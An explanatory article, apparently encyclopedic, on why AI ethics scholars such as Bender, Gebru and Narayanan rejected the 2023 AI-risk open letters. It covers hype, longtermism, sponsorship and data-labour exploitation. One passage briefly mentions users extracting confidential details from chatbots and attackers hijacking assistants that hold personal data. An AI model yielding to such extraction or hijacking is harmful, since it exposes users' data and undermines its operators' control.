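# Why AI ethics scholars declined to sign open letters on AI risk

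## The letters and what a missing signature can show

Since March 2023, researchers, campaigners and company executives have signed a series of open letters warning that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophe or human extinction. Two letters from 2023 started the debate. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months (the pause letter). In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement). Some of the most cited living computer scientists signed one or both, and further letters followed in 2025 and 2026. Many well-known scholars of AI ethics did not sign, and some publicly explained why.

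AI ethics scholars study the social effects of AI systems, such as bias, surveillance, working conditions and who is accountable for mistakes. They come from computing, law, linguistics, philosophy and the social sciences. AI safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who worry mainly that advanced AI will escape human control or cause mass death. These labels are rough. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) divides the field in much the same way but warns that the borders are fluid and that researchers dispute the terms. Some signers also share the concerns of both groups. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics and AI lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and signed the extinction statement, spoke to NPR (2023) about both near-term effects on minority populations and longer-term catastrophe.

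Four terms recur in the dispute. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. A longtermist may treat even a small chance of extinction as more pressing than large harms today, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. A person can also fear extinction without being a longtermist, out of concern for people now alive. Present harms are harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, unlicensed use of people's writing and images, and low pay for the workers who label data and moderate content. Hype means overstating what AI systems can do, whether by predicting disaster or by promising miracle cures.

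The AI ethics scholars who objected called the warnings speculative and argued that they advertised the products they warned about. The scholars did not want to lend credibility to the chief executives who had signed. They also complained that the letters did not mention the exploitation of workers or the taking of data, and many feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms.

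### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, though press coverage began about a week later. It asked every AI lab to pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", the model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

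The letter contains much more than its central request. It asks whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether people should automate away all the jobs, and whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humanity. It also lists measures for governments to adopt, including new regulators, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. Signing therefore meant accepting many separate claims, or putting up with the ones the signer disagreed with.

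The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, describes its purpose as steering powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else first learned of the text when the Institute privately asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student study of early signers, reports that the Institute recruited hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication. After that, anyone could sign through a form on the website.

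Someone shared the embargoed letter on social media before its planned release, and people added false signatures, some of them maliciously. The Institute tightened its checks only after this. It vouched for the signatories "on top of the list", but that assurance does not clearly cover the thousands of names below. The total number of signers is also uncertain. Kahn (2023), reporting on 29 March, counted more than 1,100, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Struckman and Kupiec put the number above 50,000 within two months, whereas the Institute's counter shows 31,810. Unverified entries may explain the gap. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) described the signers as "experts, researchers, industry figures and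 other leaders", although anyone could sign.

The organisers' aims are less clear than the letter's request. In the FAQs, the Future of Life Institute said its "central hope" was that the competing companies would stop and coordinate, and added that the proposal could help build political will for regulation. Six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. The two accounts are compatible, since people often ask for things they do not expect to get. But they leave a signer's position unclear, because someone could have signed to make a literal demand or to raise the alarm.

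### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in 22 words that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". It does not propose a pause, a law or a regulator, and it does not estimate how likely extinction is, explain how it might happen, or say what anyone should do first.

The Center released the sentence on 30 May 2023. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers, whom he described as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. The published list also includes the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the climate scientist Alan Robock. The Center sorted its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Among company chiefs, it listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario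 Amodei of Anthropic as scientists and Sam Altman of OpenAI as a notable figure.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement was more selective than the pause letter. The organisers sought out prominent people. Others could submit their names through a form, but the organisers published only those who met their standard of prominence. In *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they reported that they had verified signatories by email or personal contact. The press release also mentions ethicists among the signers, so moral philosophers were not uniformly opposed to the statement.

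The Center for AI Safety wrote on the statement's page that it wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows, and that everyone knows the others know. A researcher who privately fears extinction but expects colleagues to laugh may speak up after seeing those colleagues' names on a list. In 2025, the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* again described the statement's purpose as establishing a consensus about AI risks. Given that aim, the signatories' names matter at least as much as the statement's wording.

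### What a signature can mean

Some signers endorse every line of a letter. Others support the main request and tolerate the rest, and some want the public to pay attention, though they expect nothing from the request itself. Struckman and Kupiec heard from 37 early signers of the pause letter. All of them agreed with it to some extent, but few said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of it, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Thirty-seven volunteers cannot represent the more than 30,000 people who signed, but their answers are enough to show that a signature on that letter is weak evidence that the signer accepted any particular claim in it.

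A shorter text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement and, within days, wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, deserving similar effort. He had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". Headlines in *The New York Times* and on the BBC then presented all the signatories, including him, as warning of extinction. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

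Schneier's experience helps explain why a scholar might accept a sentence and still refuse to sign it. Signing a letter, unlike writing an article, leaves the sponsor and the press to choose the words around each claim. The Center headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signed sentence is about how much priority the risk should receive, while the headline is about how big the risk is, and a careful reader could accept one and reject the other. The Future of Life Institute likewise published policy recommendations on 12 April, after many people had already signed, though it did note that its answers to common questions might not reflect the signers' views.

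A scholar could also decline to sign without thinking the statement false. One reason is the other names on the list. If the purpose is to show that serious people share a concern, each signer adds to the standing of the rest. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are three of the first five names now on the Center's page. A scholar who has spent years criticising such companies might agree that preventing extinction deserves priority but decline to help present their heads as responsible guardians. Another might accept the ranking of risks but distrust the sponsor, or think that publishing a sentence about extinction at that moment would push other problems aside.

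Brevity makes this worse in one respect, because with so little text to go on, the public will judge the message largely by who organised it and who signed it, and a hesitant scholar may object to those people. The brevity seems to have been necessary, though. As a reader of the Center's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, observed on the forum LessWrong, the statement had to say little to attract such an impressive list of signatories, since each extra claim gives somebody a reason to refuse.

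### Evidence about people who did not sign

Strictly speaking, a scholar can decline to sign only if asked. The best evidence of a refusal would be the scholar's own report of being asked and saying no, which the organisers could confirm or deny. Firm cases among AI ethics scholars are hard to find for the two 2023 texts, because the invitations were private and people who turn one down have little reason to announce it.

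A scholar may publicly refuse to sign a letter without having been invited to sign it. Whether they were invited matters little for the pause letter, because its form was open to every reader, which amounted to an invitation. Unlike a missing signature, a public refusal usually comes with reasons that other people can test. Those reasons may not be the whole motive, and scholars who publish them are probably more outspoken than those who declined silently, so they cannot speak for the entire field.

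Other critics' names are simply missing, which alone doesn't show why they didn't sign. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and had warned about AI for years, yet his name was not on the extinction statement when it appeared. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Center also posted *Statement on AI Extinction*, readers guessed that the organisers had failed to reach him, that he had not found the time, or that they had preferred not to ask someone so controversial. Any of these is possible, and none involves disagreement about the risk. A reader on LessWrong noticed that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was missing from both lists, although the pause letter cites his book *Superintelligence* in support of its case. Even someone willing to sign could be missing from a list at first. Another LessWrong reader complained that the Center had stopped adding new names at least a day before the public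 launch.

A critic's published writing can narrow the possible reasons for a missing signature, but it does not establish which one is right. In a comment on *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Mark Alfano complained of "an embarrassing amount of AI-hype" in the pause letter. The comment is good evidence that he objected to the letter, but Vardi's example shows why it is unsafe to conclude that the objection decided whether he signed. A scholar's response to one letter also does not establish their view of another. Daily Nous listed the philosopher Seth Lazar among the pause letter's signers, and about two months later Lazar joined the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan in criticising the extinction statement.

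A general dislike of joint statements cannot explain all the absences. In November 2023, the sociologist Alondra Nelson signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), along with the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two organisations that study and campaign against present harms. The signers urged governments to hear from a wider range of people on AI policy, especially from outside the Global North. They warned that treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on AI could further concentrate power in the tech industry. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed the communique.

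## March 2023: researchers cited in the pause letter reject it

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter opened by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote cites twelve works in support, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Within days, the paper's four listed authors had rejected the letter. They were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's research on AI ethics; and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major.

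Their paper was already well known, partly because, as Kahn noted, it contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru. It is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The title compares them to parrots because they can produce fluent sentences without understanding them. In slides for a talk, Bender (2022) listed the risks the paper had raised. Ever larger models harm the environment, and they are so expensive that fewer researchers can take part. Their training text is full of dominant viewpoints, and developers document little of it. The output can reproduce oppression and mislead readers.

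None of these risks requires a machine that rivals human intelligence, and people who believe such a machine exists are easier to mislead. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* (2023) reported that Gebru made this complaint about the letter. She said one of the paper's main points was that claiming that language models have human-competitive intelligence is one of their biggest harms. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" she said.

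In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Tegmark replied for the Institute that citing someone only means claiming that they endorse the sentence that cites them. This is a fair answer to a scholar who accepts the claim but dislikes the request for a pause, but a poor one to Gebru, because the sentence she supposedly endorsed contains the phrase she rejects. The Institute could instead have written that large language models pose serious risks, which the paper does support.

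Other cited researchers disagreed among themselves. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, had co-written a paper on how AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen such threats. She took existential risk seriously but objected to the letter's account of its source. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter, saying it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

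### The measures they supported

The four authors replied jointly on 31 March through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) says in its summary that the harms of "so-called AI" are already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

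They also agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023) quotes them endorsing provenance and watermarking systems, which record where media came from or mark it as synthetic. They noted that they had proposed such measures in 2021. Coldewey's *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (2023) reprints their further demand for laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and the design of their models. They also wanted developers to be accountable for their products' outputs.

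The Institute had asked for auditing, new regulators and liability for harm, none of which conflicted with what the four authors wanted. They still rejected the letter, mainly because in their view "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its useful parts. They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" would lead readers to worry about imaginary machines instead of the companies claiming to build them.

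The Institute had also called for institutions to help people cope with the economic and political disruption "that AI will cause". According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023), the four replied that it was not their role to adjust to what "a few privileged individuals" decide to build. They wrote that the race towards larger models results from decisions made for profit, which regulation can change.

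This criticism is only partly fair to the letter as a whole. The letter's central request was to stop building larger models, so it did not treat them as inevitable, and the Institute supported the request with examples of technologies that societies had restrained, including human cloning. But the letter did assume that the disruption would come, and it gave far more space to coping with that disruption than to who would profit from it.

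The statement lists three present dangers: the explosion of synthetic media, the concentration of power in a few hands, and the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" behind commercial models. The third raises questions of evidence, which the next section discusses.

### Bender's line-by-line reading

Bender had already gone through the letter paragraph by paragraph on Twitter, and then in a blog post. *Computing* quoted her as saying it was "just dripping with AI hype". Much of her analysis concerns how small word choices in the letter assign responsibility.

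The Institute had described laboratories racing to build "digital minds" that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control. Bender accepted that there was a race, but denied that anyone had developed a digital mind or was developing one. She said OpenAI could control ChatGPT by not offering it to the public as an easy source of text. She granted that researchers had open questions about how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, but thought they would be better placed to answer them if companies disclosed their data, designs and training methods.

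She sorted the letter's goals in the same way. She was happy for researchers to make systems more accurate, transparent and interpretable. But she thought "loyal" suggested an independent being with allegiances, and she took "aligned" as a code word for fantasies about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as people across nearly all tasks. She supported liability but disliked the phrase "AI-caused harm" because it leaves out the people who decide to deploy a system. She also supported public research funding, but would have prioritized fields outside computer science that study these systems' effects.

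Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* (2023) repeats Emily Bender's summary of *Stochastic Parrots*. She said the paper was about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature, and had never been about "too powerful AI."

Bender's argument about control addresses only part of the Future of Life Institute's concern, which was about predicting AI systems as well as controlling them. A company that can withdraw a product may still be unable to predict what it will do while people are using it. Bender also said that nobody was in the process of making a digital mind. Many commercial laboratories openly aim to build AGI, as the Institute pointed out in its answers to common questions, but Bender evidently meant that their methods were not leading there. That was a judgement about the systems of March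 2023, and later systems could provide evidence against it.

Bender's criticism of the letter's evidence was stronger. To support the claim that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", the Institute cited OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Bender dismissed the report as advertising copy and the paper as speculative fiction.

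The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had no part in Margaret Mitchell's paper or statement, made the same point more soberly in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023). She wrote that nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could reproduce the experiments in the *Sparks* paper, because nobody else had the training data or the version of GPT-4 that was tested. She could not accept the paper as support for "such a huge claim". One reason she gave for not signing the letter was that doing so might "fan the flames of AI hype". She was one of the few people that week who explained why they had not signed. She studies machine intelligence more than its social effects, so the worry about hype was not confined to AI ethics scholars.

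### Three risks, each in two versions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student, published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, on 29 March 2023. They agreed with the Institute that misinformation, safety and the effect on labour were among the main risks of AI. In each case, they argued, the Institute had chosen a speculative version of the problem and ignored the version that was already hurting people.

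| Risk | The letter's version, as AI Snake Oil reads it | The version the article calls real |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Malicious actors flood the public with machine-written propaganda | People rely on false but plausible output |
| Labour | Language models make all jobs obsolete | Companies use AI to exploit labour and take power from workers |
| Safety | Humanity loses control to superior machines | Attackers exploit security flaws in chatbots and assistants |

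Kapoor and Narayanan applied this argument to misinformation. The Institute had asked whether people should let machines flood information channels "with propaganda and untruth". Kapoor and Narayanan took this as a prediction that language models would make propaganda easy to write, so propagandists would run deliberate campaigns with much more of it and deceive more people. They disputed the last step, arguing that producing false text is easy and the hard part is getting people to see it. Models good enough to write disinformation had been freely available for some time, and as of March 2023 the two researchers had seen no prominent campaign that used one.

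In their own version, the harm is unintentional. A language model learns to produce plausible text, which may or may not be true. People tend to trust automated systems too much, which psychologists call automation bias, so some will accept a wrong answer where accuracy matters. The technology site CNET, which did not intend to deceive anyone, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

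The two versions lead to different policies. Someone who fears propagandists will want to restrict access to powerful models, which gives companies a respectable reason for secrecy. OpenAI had cited this reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. Someone who fears careless use will want to let outsiders inspect the models and to set rules for the firms that put them into search engines or medical software. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore favored regulation through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for different uses.

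CNET's mistakes are good evidence that false output gets published, but they do not show how many readers acted on the advice or lost money as a result. The absence of a prominent disinformation campaign by March 2023 is weak support for calling the danger speculative, since propagandists might have needed more time. Kapoor and Narayanan also read the Institute's question more narrowly than its wording requires, because "untruth" covers CNET's errors too. The letter is vague about who would do the flooding, which let readers assume different culprits.

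The safety comparison has a different weakness, because risks from current models do not show that risks from more capable ones are unreal. By March 2023 users had already coaxed confidential details out of nearly every released chatbot, and the article warns that attackers could hijack assistants with access to personal data. These risks are present because they don't require a more capable model. The Institute wanted to act before more capable models existed, so it could not have offered the kind of evidence that the security flaws provide. But it could have offered a better argument that such models were coming than the two documents in its footnote.

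Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that a pause could work. Language models were much cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and one comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, could already run on a laptop. They thought such programs would be impossible to contain. This is a persuasive objection to containing AI in general, but the Institute's request was narrower. According to its FAQs, the request was aimed at the "very small pool of actors" able to train systems beyond GPT-4. A stronger criticism is that a pause would have left every existing product on the market, including any that were causing harm.

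### The hype argument in steps

Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter an example of "criti-hype", a term that the historian of technology Lee Vinsel had coined for criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises. *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay in a journal of the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, turned the same term on the letter and complained of its "drastic doomsday mood". The critics seldom wrote the argument out in full. Put in order, it goes like this:

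1. Someone warns that AI may replace humanity or end civilisation. The warning makes sense only if AI is extremely powerful, or soon will be.
2. Readers conclude that the systems already on sale are close to being that powerful.
3. Buyers, investors and governments act on this belief. Customers trust the product, investors put money into the company, and officials defer to its managers or accept their reasons for secrecy.
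4. People start to talk about what the machine will do instead of what the company has done, and responsibility moves from the builders to the machine.

The letter's phrase "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" implies that AI could become very powerful. That implication comes from the Institute's wording, and not every warning of catastrophe depends on that idea. Dori-Hacohen's research describes how ordinary systems could lead to disaster by influencing important decisions. A warning based on that research would present AI as widespread and unreliable, which companies would be unlikely to advertise.

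The critics of March 2023 did not measure what readers of the letter infer about existing products. They argued from its wording and from people's general tendency to see a mind behind fluent text. A survey or experiment could measure this, for instance by showing the letter to only some participants and then asking all of them how far they would trust a chatbot.

How buyers, investors and officials respond is also an empirical question, and their response could help or harm AI companies. Fear may drive customers away or lead governments to regulate. The Future of Life Institute listed some early reactions in its FAQs. In the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI. Neither request would have helped OpenAI's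 sales. But these reactions are weak evidence about the letter's effect, because the Institute selected them and the Center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter.

The evidence about what sways investors concerns the companies' own promises more than their critics' warnings. The AI Now Institute later described current chatbots as brilliant marketing for the idea that great advances are "just around the corner". It also pointed to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI by its ability to make $100 billion in profits. This suggests that claims that AGI is near are useful for raising money, but it does not establish that a letter asking companies to stop has the same effect.

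The shift from builders to machines is partly a matter of language, and the letter's wording supports the critics on this point. The phrases "AI-caused harm" and disruptions "that AI will cause" leave out the companies. Rehak (2026) counts the idea that AI systems act and make decisions among the narratives that have shaped public debate since ChatGPT. Whether such phrases lead courts or lawmakers to excuse companies is another empirical question. The Institute asked for liability in the same sentence, and a liability law has to make some person or firm pay, however its supporters describe machines.

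The Future of Life Institute replied to the charge of hype. It wrote that current systems were already general and competitive with people at many tasks, and that no law of nature rules out AGI. It allowed that it might be wrong, but said the implications would be profound if it was right. This reply addresses the accusation of exaggeration, since saying that AI is powerful isn't an overstatement if AI really is that powerful or soon becomes so. It doesn't address the claims about readers and buyers, because a true statement about a product's power can advertise it just as well as a false one. Later evidence about what AI can do therefore bears on only part of the argument, which may be one reason Bender was still making the charge in 2026, as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) records.

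### The sponsor and the missing definition

Some critics objected to the Future of Life Institute itself. In their statement, the four authors wrote that a focus on hypothetical risks belongs to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignores actual harms. Popular Science reported that critics traced longtermism's roots to the eugenics movement and saw the letter's concerns as a diversion from the real problems of language models. The philosopher Émile Torres accused longtermists of having created the problem they now feared. Torres said they had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them, and companies had started building it.

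If Torres's story is right, it is a reason to distrust the Institute's judgement about AGI, but not a reason to think the warning false. The letter also doesn't depend on longtermism, since it never appeals to the interests of people in the distant future. Someone who cares only about people now alive has good reason to fear "loss of control of our civilization". The objection is a stronger reason not to sign the letter than to reject its warning. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treats questionable ideas as given and so promotes "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that benefits the Institute's supporters.

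The Institute addressed present harms in its FAQs, published on the same day as the four authors' statement. It called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labour and the environment "deeply concerning", and listed measures it supported, such as the European Union's AI Act. It said the two kinds of work do not exclude each other. This partly answered the complaint, but the signatories had not signed the FAQs, and few of the people who heard about the letter will have read them.

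PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Institute €3,531,696 in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Fox Business added that Elon Musk had donated $10 million in 2015 and served as an external adviser. Reuters first called the foundation the Institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018, and some people suspected him of trying to slow down a competitor. Tegmark called the idea "hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

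That denial concerns Musk's intentions, but a pause could have helped OpenAI's rivals whatever he intended, as Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023). GPT-4 was thought to be the strongest model, so a ban on training anything stronger would stop OpenAI from training a better one while other companies caught up, including several whose staff had signed. The Institute said in its FAQs, in answer to a question about rival countries, that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. If that was right, rival companies could not have caught up either, but it is then unclear how much safety work the laboratories could have finished in that time.

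Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The letter does not define the phrase, though the request depends on it. The Institute replied that most researchers regard the total computation used in training as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

To enforce such a threshold, regulators would have had to know how much computation went into GPT-4, which OpenAI had not disclosed, and into each competitor's next model. The pause therefore depended on the kind of disclosure the four authors were asking for. A threshold would also have missed some gains in capability. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in March 2023 that larger models were no longer the main source of new abilities, and that developers were gaining more by connecting existing models to each other and to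 outside tools. On that view, a company could have respected the pause and still released much more capable products.

Some readers accepted most of this and supported the letter anyway. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* (2023) called the criticisms "good and necessary" and was very skeptical of anything Musk said. But it argued that the technology seemed to be changing faster than society could follow, and that a brief pause seemed a minor request. This is probably the most sensible defense of the letter, because it doesn't depend on digital minds or a trustworthy sponsor.

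### Why signatories signed

Many signatories had more in common with the critics than was apparent from the public argument. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from their own university, 143 people in all. Of the 37 who contributed, 21 gave interviews and most of the others filled in online forms.

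About three in four of the people they approached did not take part. The sample also leans towards MIT, where Tegmark teaches. Participants approved the passages about themselves before publication, which protected them from misquotation but also let them tidy up the reasons they had given. At least one interviewee, a former Microsoft vice-president, had not signed.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Several of them hoped the letter would have other effects. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, since "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave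 as expected, would have been content with more public attention to the risks, even without a pause.

Few of the signatories who replied shared the letter's emphasis on existential risk. They worried about chatbots that sound better informed than they are, people growing attached to software, lost jobs and the power of a handful of companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. The letter's opponents might have listed the same worries. The replies also count against any suggestion that these signatories were mostly longtermists.

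The interviews are good evidence against the accusation that the letter was a marketing exercise or a scheme of Musk's, since people who sign because they are worried about moderators' pay are not trying to sell chatbots. But the hype argument is not about motives. The letter could lead readers to trust chatbots more whether its signatories were cynical or sincere, and may do so more readily if they were obviously sincere. The interviews even help the critics in one respect, because signatories discussed present harms at length with two students, while newspapers reported the main text and the famous names.

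The signatories' case for signing also rested on a prediction about the letter's effects. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He signed because, "given the main signatories", it could have an impact on the public. He expected the attention to be useful even if the text was mistaken. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues on *Stochastic Parrots* expected the text to determine what people paid attention to. In the spring of 2023, neither side had evidence that could settle the matter.

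## Workers and data: what the 2023 letters left out

In March 2023, Gebru, Bender and their colleagues complained that the pause letter overlooked exploited workers and "massive data theft". DAIR, Gebru's institute, reposted their statement when the extinction statement came out in May. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, a DAIR engineer, who accused AI companies of "profiting from exploited labor and stolen data". Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender later made the argument more fully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that chatbots depend on work taken from artists and authors without payment, and on repetitive and often traumatic data labelling by people with little power to refuse bad terms.

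In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?", and cited in a footnote an early study of how language models might affect the labour market. Both passages concern jobs that AI could eliminate. The letter does not mention the people who already do low-paid work to build AI systems, or the writers and photographers whose work developers copy. The watermarking and provenance systems it proposed were not meant to record whose work went into training.

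The objectors were right that neither the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement nor its press release mentions jobs or data. In the release, the Center did call it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, and Hendrycks named "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks.

### From scraped text to chatbot

Developers need copied text and paid human judgement at different stages. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine, described how both went into ChatGPT:

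1. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet. Scraping means copying web pages automatically, usually without asking the people who wrote them.
2. Engineers trained a language model on this text. The model learned to write fluently, but it also picked up the abuse in the text, and GPT-3 was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to find and remove the abuse by hand.
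3. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to an outsourcing firm, whose workers read them and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.
4. Engineers used the labelled passages to train a second program, which detects text of this kind.
5. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT to catch such text before it reached the user. The company could also use it to clean the training text of later models.

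Workers also test chatbots after release for problems such as false answers or instructions for violence, Silva writes in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an article for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies.

Researchers had combined scraping with cheap labelling long before ChatGPT. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru trace the practice to ImageNet, a collection of images that computer scientists scraped from the internet and released in 2009. People on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform labelled the images, sometimes for a few cents a task. In 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet recognised objects far more accurately than its rivals, and the technique behind it soon dominated the field.

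### Labelling in Nairobi

The outsourcing firm was Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India and markets itself as an "ethical AI" business. Perrigo read payslips and internal documents and interviewed four workers, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI had signed three contracts in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and around three dozen people did the work. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Three of the four interviewed said Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some well over 1,000 words long. All four said the work had scarred them mentally.

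Sama disputed much of this. It said the target was 70 passages, that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. It said workers could see licensed therapists individually, but one of the four told Perrigo that managers had repeatedly refused such requests. The two accounts of the workload are hard to reconcile, but the pay was low by either. The bottom of Sama's range was slightly below $1.52, the hourly minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to the detector, and said Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care.

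Sama stopped the work eight months early, saying that OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories during a separate project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Workers said managers had also blamed bad publicity about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to projects that paid less, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from disturbing content, the staff replied that the job was how they provided for their families.

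Perrigo's investigation appeared two months before the pause letter, and the essay by Williams and colleagues appeared in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adrienne Williams had been an Amazon delivery driver, and Milagros Miceli had studied data labellers in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina. With Gebru, they argued that talk of superintelligent machines distracts the public from the people who make AI systems work. They described content moderators in Kenya who had 50 seconds to judge a video, whatever its length, and Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who supplied labelled selfies for facial recognition.

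In the essay, Williams, Miceli and Gebru argued from examples. They counted Amazon's warehouse staff and drivers alongside data labellers, so their "millions of underpaid workers" were not all doing data work. They also complained that their own side, people working on ethical AI, had concentrated on bias and transparency and that labour was not central to their discussions, so AI safety advocates were not alone in overlooking data workers.

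### Data workers since 2023

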